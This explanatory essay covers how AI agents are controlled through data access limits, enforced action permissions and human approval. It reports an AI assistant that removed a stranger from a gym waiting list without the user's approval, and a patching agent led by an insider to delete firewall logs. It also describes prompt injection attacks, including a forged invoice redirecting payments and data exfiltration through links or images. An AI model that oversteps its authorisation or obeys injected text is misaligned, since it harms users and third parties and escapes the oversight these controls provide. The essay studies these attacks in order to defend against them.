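# Controlling AI systems through data access, action permissions and human approval

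## What does it mean to control what an AI system may see, do and decide?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, send messages or spend money as well as produce text. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. An agent can make mistakes that a chatbot can't, such as deleting a database or paying the wrong person. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to decide what information it can reach, which actions it may take, and which of those actions need a person's approval.

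Data access restrictions, action permissions and human approval control what an AI system may see, do and decide, respectively. A data access restriction limits the information the system can read or pass on. An action permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, that allows an action, refuses it or holds it for approval. Human approval means that a person authorises a particular action before the system carries it out.

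*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself produces only text. A surrounding program, the runtime, gives it the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. To use a tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format, with the tool's name and details such as which file to open or which account to pay. The runtime reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there until the task is complete. Action permissions and human approval both work in the interval that always exists between the model's request and the runtime carrying it out.

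### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, who send their invoices by email. The agent opens each email and finds the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. It then compares the invoice with the company's purchase order and, if the two match, instructs the bank to pay.

The company first decides what the agent may read. The agent needs the mailbox where suppliers send invoices and the purchase orders, but not the managing director's mail or the payroll files. The IT department therefore issues a credential (a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it use a system) that gives access only to the invoice mailbox and the purchase orders. If the agent later malfunctions, or an outsider gains influence over it, the agent cannot leak salaries because it cannot read them. The credential also lets the agent read purchase orders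 but not change them, because an agent that could edit them could make any invoice match. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, makes the same distinction between reading and writing.

Strangers can still write to the invoice mailbox. A fraudster might send an invoice and write in it that the supplier's bank details have changed and all payments should go to a new account. This would be a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that an AI agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Restricting the agent's data access would help little, because the agent has to read invoices to do its job.

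Action permissions can stop the fraud at a later point. The company sets up its payment system to accept a payment from the agent only if it is for €5,000 or less and goes to a supplier on an existing register, at the account number listed there. The agent has no permission to edit the register. The forged sentence may still lead the model to request a transfer to the new account, but the payment system will reject the request.

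Payments above €5,000 need a person's approval, so an invoice for €12,000 waits until someone in the accounts department has reviewed and authorised it. IMDA describes several degrees of human involvement, from a person who directs and approves every step to a person who only observes, with a possible audit afterwards. Between these extremes, an agent may need approval at every significant step, such as any payment, or only at critical steps and failures. One of IMDA's examples of a critical step is a payment above a predefined amount, as in the furniture maker's case. Lowering the company's threshold to zero would require someone to approve every payment, which would take up much of that person's day.

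IMDA also separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions it may take, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide when and how to act. An agent that follows a rigid script but can move millions of euros has a large action-space and little autonomy, and the reverse is true of an agent that can plan as it likes inside a sealed test environment. The furniture maker could therefore switch to a far more capable model, with more freedom to plan its own work, without changing the €5,000 limit.

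### Four stages of automated work

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A machine can take over each stage to a greater or lesser extent. The invoice agent gathers information when it opens the mail, analyses it when it compares the invoice with the order, chooses whether to pay or query the bill, and acts when it sends the transfer.

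Data access restrictions apply when the agent gathers information. Action permissions and human approval apply after it chooses an action but before it acts. The agent analyses and chooses inside the model, where the company cannot add controls, so the company can only limit what goes in and what comes out. Suppose a registered supplier sends the same €900 invoice twice by mistake, and the agent treats the copy as a new bill. Every rule described above allows the second payment, because the supplier is genuine, the account is right and the sum is under the limit.

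Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A clerk who used to open every invoice now sees only the large ones, after the agent has matched and summarised them. The clerk still makes the final decision on a €12,000 payment but has fewer chances to notice that something about a supplier looks odd. Too many requests for approval can also cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention.

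### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about automation often describe a person's role by its position relative to "the loop", the process by which a system reaches a decision and acts on it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The usual definitions now have three positions, which DiNapoli takes from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on weapons. With a person in the loop, the system can act only on a human command. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone monitors it and can override it. With people out of the loop, it acts without any human input.

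With the invoice agent, the clerk is in the loop for the €12,000 payment, but nobody is in the loop for the €300 payment. If the company held small payments until six o'clock and let the clerk cancel any of them before then, the clerk would be on the loop for those payments.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the US Department of Defense to stop using these terms, partly because whether a person is in the loop depends on which activity the loop covers. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. A driver who steers and decides when to switch the system on is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only on it if the loop is managing speed and distance. The same ambiguity arises with invoices. Nobody is in the loop of paying one €300 bill, but the manager who set the €5,000 limit could claim to be in the loop of paying suppliers.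 DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum for how much a person must contribute. Both objections seem right. The terms are still convenient shorthand, provided that the speaker names the action they refer to and does not assume that a human in the loop can do much.

A person overseeing an AI system needs time, knowledge and skill to do something useful, according to John McDermid in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). The time must be long enough to understand what the system proposes. The knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system, or the person may end up "simply clicking 'OK'". Of the three, time is often the scarcest for a person on the loop, and Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* warns that events will often move too fast for the person to intervene. McDermid argues that people who cannot intervene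 can still exercise control beforehand, by deciding whether the system is safe enough to run. The furniture maker did something like this when it decided to let its small payments go out unseen.

### Four principles from 1975

Computer scientists worked out much of the reasoning behind these controls when several users first had to share one machine. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and offered eight design principles to make the flaws fewer and less serious. Four of these principles come up often in work on AI agents.

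Least privilege means that a program should have only the access its current task needs. Similarly, a homeowner might give a plumber the front-door key but not the key to the safe, and take the door key back when the job is done. Saltzer and Schroeder supported the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations of misuse, because fewer programs could have misused the access. The invoice agent's narrow credential follows this principle.

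Refusal by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "fail-safe defaults", means that the system blocks everything except what someone has expressly allowed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which nobody outside can use to get in. The staff therefore need no list of thieves. The argument for refusal by default is that mistakes are more likely to be noticed. If the furniture maker forgets to add a real supplier to its register, the supplier goes unpaid and soon complains. If the company instead kept a list of known fraudsters and left one off, it would pay the fraudster and might never notice.

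The third principle, "complete mediation", is to check every access. An office door that reads a badge on every entry will keep out an employee who lost their job an hour ago, but a receptionist who knows them might let them in. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that agents' access should likewise be decided at each tool call, instead of through one broad credential issued at the start.

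Another principle is to require two keys, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "separation of privilege" and illustrated with a bank safe-deposit box. The customer holds one key and the bank the other, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. Approval of large payments works the same way, with the agent proposing a payment and the clerk authorising it. This protects the company only if the clerk checks the payment independently. If the clerk reads only the agent's summary, a forged invoice that deceives the agent will probably deceive the clerk too.

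Saltzer and Schroeder saw a violation of any of these principles as a sign of possible trouble that deserves a careful look, but they did not regard the principles as absolute rules. The furniture maker uses one key for every payment under €5,000, which may be sensible if the company can absorb the occasional loss.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

The furniture maker could have written "Never pay more than €5,000 without approval" in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the runtime places ahead of each task. This would have been easier than reconfiguring its payment system, and it would probably have worked most of the time.

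The instruction reaches the model as text alongside the invoices, and the model's next output depends on all of it. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that each fed trusted and untrusted material into one shared context. They point out that security guidance in an agent's instruction files takes effect only through the model, so text that arrives later can bypass it. A forged message could do that, and the model could also misread a decimal point. Google's advice to developers uses a similar example, a prompt telling an agent never to refund more than the order total. Prompt injection could override such a line, a developer may weaken it while rewording the prompt, and a new version of the model may respond to it differently.

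A check can instead run in ordinary code outside the model. If the model writes a call to pay €50,000, the code compares that amount with a €5,000 limit and blocks the payment. The code never reads the invoice, so no wording in the invoice can affect it. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, while the program around the model enforces what it may do. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a user of a shared computer and the runtime to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which limits what each user's programs can access even if the user is dishonest or careless.

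Such a check must run where the agent cannot tamper with it. But in all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code controlling access to files ran with the same privileges as the code processing incoming text, so no real barrier separated the two.

A check can also work correctly and still enforce too little. The €5,000 limit applies to each payment, so ten payments of €4,900 would all pass. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions is one of the main unsolved problems in the field. They also warn against confusing authentication, which establishes who is making a request, with authorisation, which establishes whether that request is allowed. A valid credential shows that the request came from the invoice agent, but not that anyone at the company wanted this bill paid.

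### What training adds

Developers also train models to behave well. Unlike other safeguards, training changes the model itself, so that it more often recognises a forged notice or stops to query a strange invoice. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks and reported that this significantly improved their defences against prompt injections hidden in outside material. Google still added separate detectors and system-level safeguards, because training makes a bad action less likely but doesn't rule it out.

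Enforced limits, by contrast, hold whatever the model does, but they take no account of what an invoice means. The €5,000 rule would not catch the duplicate €900 bill. A well-trained model might, because training shapes how a model analyses and chooses, which outside controls cannot do. This is the practical reason to combine fixed rules with defences that rely on a model's judgement, as *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommends. Surapani and colleagues argue on security grounds that agent safety "cannot be reduced to model alignment", the effort to make a model pursue what people intend.

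Each safeguard also affects what a company gives up by using the other. A company that distrusted its model completely could cut the payment limit to zero, but then the agent couldn't pay anyone. Better training means fewer mistakes within any given limit, which makes a higher limit tempting. But the limit is there for when the training fails, so the furniture maker would do better to base it on the loss it could bear than on how well the agent has done so far.

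## Which capabilities should be restricted, and by which control?

The furniture maker could limit its agent's payments because every payment has an amount. Most of an agent's other actions have no such number. Deleting a folder or emailing a customer may be harmless or very damaging, depending on the folder and the customer. Whoever deploys the agent needs some way to judge these actions before deciding whether to allow them, refuse them or hold them for approval.

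### Six tests for an action

Official guidance and technical papers use different lists of tests, but most of them come down to six questions:

- How much harm could the action do?
- Can anyone undo it?
- Does it reach people or systems outside the user's own?
- Does it affect someone's rights?
- Did the user clearly ask for it?
- Is there time for a person to check it first?

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by the first two alone. A minor incident in Australia suggests that two are not enough. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, pointed out that the user had not explicitly approved the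 removal and that the agent could not reverse it. Losing a place on a waiting list is a small harm, so a test based on the size of the harm would probably have allowed the removal. But it harmed a stranger, and the user had asked only for a gym class.

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on its consequences. IMDA compares an agent that schedules meetings, which can move a meeting it got wrong, with one that emails people outside the company. It also warns that a change to a database may become hard to reverse once it has led to a sale or a contract. An agent that reads a medical record changes nothing, but if the record then leaks, nobody can make it private again.

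According to IMDA, an agent with access to outside systems can do more harm, because it may leak data to a third party or overload that party's systems with requests. It is also more likely to go wrong, because outside material may contain prompt injections.

A clear request helps only if the person making it has the authority to do so. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic into and out of the network. The agent does both, although the insider has no authority over the logs. A patching agent should not have been given the power to delete logs.

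Human approval is possible only when an action can wait for someone to review it. A clerk can check a bank transfer within the hour, but a self-driving car can't wait for a passenger to approve each use of the brakes.

### Matching controls to capabilities

These tests point to different controls for different capabilities.

| Capability | Main control | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private records | Data access restriction: only the records the task needs | The agent cannot leak what it cannot read, and nobody can undo a leak |
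| Sending data out | Action permission: listed recipients only, with human approval for new ones | The user cannot recall the data, and a prompt injection may have chosen the recipient |
| Spending money | Action permission: a limit and a list of payees, with human approval above the limit | The possible loss has a known size, so a rule can cap it |
| Deleting | Action permission where a backup exists, human approval where it does not | A backup turns a permanent loss into a delay |
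| Running code | Action permission: only in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems | Code can do many things that a reviewer would not foresee from reading it |
| Changing its own permissions | Refusal: a person makes any change from outside the agent | The agent could otherwise remove every other control |
| Deciding about a person | Human approval, by someone who can change the outcome | The harm falls on someone who may have rights in the matter and did not choose to use the agent |
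| Moving a vehicle | Pre-set limits, which people fix in advance, and a safe way to stop | Nobody has time to approve each manoeuvre |
| Using force | Human approval, within pre-set limits on target, place and time | Nobody can undo a death |

Human approval is the main control for only two of the nine capabilities. IMDA similarly prefers fixed limits where possible, and suggests human review or extra monitoring where the limits are less reliable. A rule that blocks transfers to unknown accounts works as well on the thousandth transfer as on the first, while a clerk checking each transfer may become less careful.

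The Chinese technology company Tencent has built similar distinctions into its coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, according to IMDA, the agent may read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. It also needs approval to run a command, but this is a standing permission that covers later actions without a new request. It seems odd that the broadest capability gets the longest-lasting approval. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring commands and asking again when one looks suspicious, even if the user has approved that type of command before.

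Agents should run code in a sandbox because running code may give them almost any other capability. A program can delete files, send data or make a payment if the computer it runs on allows it. Huang and Zhou recommend nested layers of containment: an isolated process, then limits on files, network connections, the rate of requests to other services, and spending. They observe that Codex CLI, a coding agent, can offer a "full-auto" mode because its sandbox limits the damage it can do. Tighter containment makes an agent less useful, so they advise looking for the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its task.

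Judging capabilities one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine a procurement agent with access to a company's finances, email and contracts, each of which has an obvious use in procurement. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on and gains all of the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Splitting the work among several agents with narrower access would have reduced the damage.

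When an agent's work affects someone's prospects, the person in charge needs to know how the agent tends to fail. X0PA, a recruitment software company, leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters. It trains them to expect certain errors from the agent, such as misreading an unusual career path, so they can give such applications a second look.

### When asking is worth the cost

Every request for approval takes a reviewer's time, and reviewers will sometimes block harmless actions. A company can weigh these drawbacks against the harm that reviewers prevent.

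Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder that looks unused. Let p be the probability that the deletion is harmful because somebody still needs the folder, and let L be the resulting loss. Let B be the value of a harmless deletion, such as the saving on storage, and C the cost of asking a reviewer. The reviewer stops a share d of harmful actions (the catch rate) and mistakenly stops a share f of harmless ones (the false-block rate).

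If the company never asks, it gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. On average the action is worth (1 − p)·B − p·L. With a reviewer, the company keeps only the fraction 1 − f of the gains and suffers only the fraction 1 − d of the losses, but it pays C every time. The action is then worth (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − d)·L − C. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that asking pays when

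p·d·L > C + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the average loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of asking plus the average value of the harmless actions the reviewer blocks.

Suppose the folder has a one in 1,000 chance of being needed (p = 0.001), and losing it would cost $10,000. The reviewer catches 90% of harmful deletions and blocks 2% of harmless ones. A harmless deletion is worth $5, and asking costs $2. The left side is 0.001 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $9.00, and the right side is about $2.10, so the company should ask. If the company keeps a backup that reduces the loss to $1,000, the left side falls to $0.90 and asking is no longer worth the cost.

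The company could also refuse the action outright, which gains nothing and loses nothing. The average value of each choice, with the other numbers unchanged, is as follows:

| Loss if the action is harmful | Allow | Ask | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $4.00 | $2.80 | $0 | Allow |
| $10,000 | −$5.00 | $1.90 | $0 | Ask |
| $100,000 | −$95.00 | −$7.10 | $0 | Refuse |

With these values, asking for human approval is the best choice when a harmful action would cause a loss of between about $2,300 and $29,000. Allowing the action is better for smaller losses, and refusing it is better for larger ones, because the 10% of harmful actions that the reviewer misses would then cost more than the agent's work is worth.

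Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA published, reached a similar arrangement without a formula. It scored each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent handles the 60% of requests that are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security and permission changes. Dayos reported saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. It did not report error rates, so the case shows that the arrangement is workable but not how safe it is.

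The calculation depends on accurate inputs, and the catch rate is easy to overestimate. At a loss of $10,000, asking for approval is worse than refusing outright if the reviewer catches fewer than about 71% of harmful deletions. Approval fatigue can also lower the catch rate as requests increase, so an unnecessary request can cost more than the $2 of time it takes. Huang and Zhou recommend first applying fixed rules that block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, so that a person reviews only the rest.

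### What the calculation leaves out

Past mistakes are a poor guide to p when attackers can influence the agent. A company might find that one deletion in 1,000 has been harmful, but an attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent attempt a harmful one.

Rights are also hard to include in L. If an agent screening job applicants wrongly rejects a few, the employer could assign a sum to each error and find that asking a recruiter costs more than it saves. But an applicant may be entitled to fair treatment even when it is not worth the employer's money. The errors may also fall mostly on one group, which an average loss per decision would not show. Such rights are better treated as a condition that any arrangement must meet than as part of L.

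Nobody has enough experience with catastrophic losses to estimate them. If an action has a one in a million chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1,000. But if that probability could be off by up to a factor of 100 in either direction, the expected loss could be anywhere from $10 to $100,000. The expected loss is also a poor guide for a company that a single such loss would bankrupt. For these actions, it is safer to withhold the capability altogether or to require two people with independent information to agree.

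### How much autonomy is too much?

Choosing a control for each action assumes that someone can list the actions in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that this list cannot be made for some agents. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program; at the third, which tools to use and how; and at the fourth, whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code available to the agent, so they can, for example, block all communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may breach security in a way that no developer foresaw.

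Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product descriptions and considered how autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They concluded that many risks grow as people give up control, and found no clear benefit from full autonomy. They relied on reasoning and examples and did not count incidents at each level of autonomy. In one example, from 1980, US computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error, which they could do because they had different warning systems to compare and enough time to compare them.

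Supporters of full autonomy say it would help researchers understand human intelligence and could compensate for human error. Some expect that artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. Many coding agents in everyday use already count as fully autonomous by the table, whereas the stricter definition excludes an agent that writes code inside a secure sandbox. The stricter definition is easier to defend, and in practice it amounts to two rules: an agent may run code only inside a boundary, and it may never move that boundary.

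The cyber agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task could be dropped before giving it to an agent. Yet Cybersecurity Dive quotes the same guidance as calling for human approval "where the cost of error is high", for instance before an agent deletes critical records. A company that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have no such actions to approve. The advice makes more sense as a sequence, and in July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges.

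IMDA is more willing to let agents take part in serious work, provided that people approve the important steps. These include high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints. IMDA considers it impractical to oversee every agent continuously at scale.

If people had to approve only irreversible actions, their workload would depend on how common those actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best available figures. It examined 998,481 tool calls by agents built on the company's models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People would therefore review about one action in 125. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have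 a person involved in some way.

These figures may be too reassuring. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the calls, and checks found that it sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. Nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering, where people can often test or undo a change before it does harm. An agent that answers customers or pays suppliers would probably take irreversible actions much more often. Anthropic also assessed each call separately, so the figures would miss a harmful series of individually reversible actions.

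Anthropic opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action. It found that new users of Claude Code let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving to monitoring. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that monitoring catches more harm, because people interrupt for many reasons, including impatience with a slow agent. Anthropic also sells the product and would bear some of the burden of a strict rule. Still, its narrower point seems right. So few actions are irreversible that, if a rule treated all actions alike, reviewers would spend most of their attention on actions that hardly need it.

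On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He hopes to secure an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Almost everyone in this debate could agree that humans must keep control, because "control" can mean approving each action, being able to stop a system or setting its limits beforehand. To affect practice, the agreement would need to specify which kind of control is enough for which actions.

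### Can market forces set the thresholds?

*The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) proposes legal requirements based on decision analysis, the study of how to make choices under uncertainty. Decision analysis defines a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources. Someone who controls the money, electricity or equipment that an action needs can therefore prevent the action, regardless of how the AI system chose it.

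Two of Tao's requirements follow from this idea. AI systems that could cause material damage or loss of life must let people intervene and override them. Users must also authorise the resources a system spends on their behalf, but they can do so in advance. For example, a passenger who orders a self-driving taxi authorises the whole journey at once. Tao would also forbid AI systems to own money, property or shares, because a system with its own resources could act without anyone's authorisation.

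Both requirements need a threshold, because a system that stopped for permission at every step would be useless. Tao would let market forces set the thresholds, perhaps with recognition from a government authority. Tao's main example is the self-driving taxi company Waymo, whose passengers can press a "Pull Aside" button but cannot take the wheel. A passenger who felt unsafe probably wouldn't order another ride. Tao infers from the large number of rides that at least some people accept this level of control.

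The inference is reasonable for passengers, who bear much of the risk, notice when a ride feels dangerous and can choose another taxi. Companies have sometimes withheld products for similar reasons. Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that technology firms had refrained from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own, because such an agent could drain a customer's bank account.

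Pedestrians and other drivers, unlike passengers, did not choose the taxi. Tao reports that self-driving cars have fewer accidents overall but twice the rate of rear-end collisions, and that some drivers in San Francisco try to avoid them. Those drivers cannot object by cancelling a ride, and the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list to someone else's agent had no similar option. A loan applicant has little more influence, because the lender buys the software.

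The earlier calculation shows how this distorts a threshold. Suppose a harmful action would cost a company $1,000 and cost other people $9,000. The company counts only its own loss, so it compares $0.90 with $2.10 and decides not to ask. If it counted everyone's loss, it would compare $9.00 with $2.10 and see that it should ask. Competition would not correct the mistake, because a rival that asked would have higher costs and no happier customers.

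Markets also respond slowly to the risk of rare disasters. A product can attract millions of users before a one-in-100-million failure happens, while approval requests inconvenience users every day. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, launched with limited security controls and permissive default settings, according to IMDA, and large companies still experimented with it.

Tao accepts part of this objection. The paper describes market forces as a first line of defence that works less well when the interests of developers and customers diverge, and it aims to address the risks that markets handle badly. It is therefore strange that Tao lets the market set the thresholds for those same risks. A software developer can reasonably choose how often an agent should ask before editing the developer's own files. But when the harm from an action would fall mainly on other people, a regulator needs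 to set the threshold, or the law needs to make the company pay for the harm so that the company considers it when setting the threshold.

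## How does restricting data access limit what an AI system can do?

An AI system can leak the data it reads or be misled by it. The furniture maker's narrow credential prevented the agent from leaking the payroll files by keeping them out of its reach, but the agent could still receive the forged invoice. When an agent has to read what strangers send, the company has to limit what the agent can do afterwards.

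### How text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and outside material as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and cannot reliably identify which parts it should follow. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older weakness in which a database runs text from an outsider as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for text that it should process but not follow.

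Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its developer's rules. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Surapani and colleagues describe it as borrowing authority, because the agent follows a stranger's instructions with the user's permissions. The possible harm therefore depends on what the agent can do at that moment, not on how cleverly the injected text is written.

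Many companies sell filters that try to detect such text. Willison distrusts them because a filter that catches 95% of attacks would count as a failure in web security. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Filters are still worth having, but a company should also plan for attacks that get past them.

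### The dangerous combination

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker reaches the agent through the untrusted content, and removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

The ways an agent can send data out are easy to overlook. An agent that cannot send email may still be able to load an image from a web address or show the user a link, and either can carry data to whoever runs the website. When researchers reported attacks of this kind on commercial products, the vendors usually responded by blocking the route the data took. But people who connect their own tools to an agent may unknowingly recreate the combination of untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. Willison's example is a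 single tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments, read private code and publish changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The third property includes changing things, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. Meta uses an imaginary email assistant and three other agents to show how a developer could restrict each property in turn.

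| Property restricted | Email assistant | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | A coding agent that filters its material by author |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Runs in a test environment without real mail | A research agent that browses the web without the user's logged-in accounts |
| Changes and external communication | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant that asks before it books or pays |

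If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them. An agent may also switch between configurations. For instance, it could research a question on the web and then open internal files, provided it permanently loses its ability to communicate before opening them.

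As the table shows, a property can be restricted without being removed. The email assistant can still send mail, but only to certain people. The furniture maker's agent reads strangers' invoices, uses internal records and pays bills, so it has all three properties. Its supplier register restricts the third, much as a list of trusted recipients would.

The rule is easy to apply when designing an agent, but it treats a whole session as risky or safe without tracking what happens to a particular email. Meta also warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

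### Labelling an email assistant's data

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, applies restrictions to each piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, used it to build an agent called FIDES at Microsoft. Suppose Maria asks such an agent to summarise her latest emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Tom. The controls work in three steps:

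1. The tool that fetches the emails gives each one two labels. The secrecy label lists who may read it: Maria, Tom and Lena for one email, and Maria, Tom and Omar for another. The trust label marks both emails as untrusted, because outsiders can write to Maria. Her own request is trusted.
2. The program around the model carries the labels along. Only people who may read every source may read something derived from them, so the summary's readers are {Maria, Tom, Lena} ∩ {Maria, Tom, Omar} = {Maria, Tom}. If any source is untrusted, so is the result.
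3. Before each action, the program checks the labels against two rules. Untrusted material must not have influenced the decision to take a consequential action, and information may go only to people on its list of readers.

The secrecy rule lets the summary go to Tom but not to an outsider, whatever the emails say. On its own, it would still let a malicious email trigger an unwanted message to Tom. The trust rule prevents that, but it also blocks what Maria asked for, because every decision the model makes after reading untrusted emails counts as untrusted, including the decision to write to Tom.

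FIDES solves this problem by withholding the emails from the model that plans the work. The program stores them in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then have a second model, which has no tools, summarise the variable's contents. The summary goes into another variable, and the planning model issues an instruction to send that variable's contents to Tom. The summary is still untrusted, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient depend only on Maria's request. A developer can allow untrusted text in the body of a message while requiring a trusted recipient.

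Some requests depend on what the emails contain. If Maria asks the agent to add a meeting to her calendar whenever someone proposes one, the planning model's next step depends on whether anyone has. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. A deceptive email might cause a wrong answer, but a single yes or no cannot contain a new instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some with prompt injections planted in the data. The table gives their results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The completion rates are for runs without attacks and are simple averages over the four types of task.

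| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 50% | 0 |

The checks stopped the attacks but made the agent less useful, and the containers restored some of that usefulness. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead in completion rate over an ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Both models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

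In the tests that produced these zeros, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. But a company labelling its own data would not know in advance where attacks will come from. After inspection, the researchers also excluded a few attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful, including some that only altered text. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't establish that labelled agents are safe.

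### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly than FIDES does. Its planning model writes the whole plan from the user's request before it has seen any emails or files. FIDES's planning model can look inside a container, but it then loses permission for some later actions.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language. The program fetches the last email, uses a second model to find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address. The second model reads the email but has no tools. Nothing in the email can add a step to the program, because the planning model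 wrote the program before the second model read the email.

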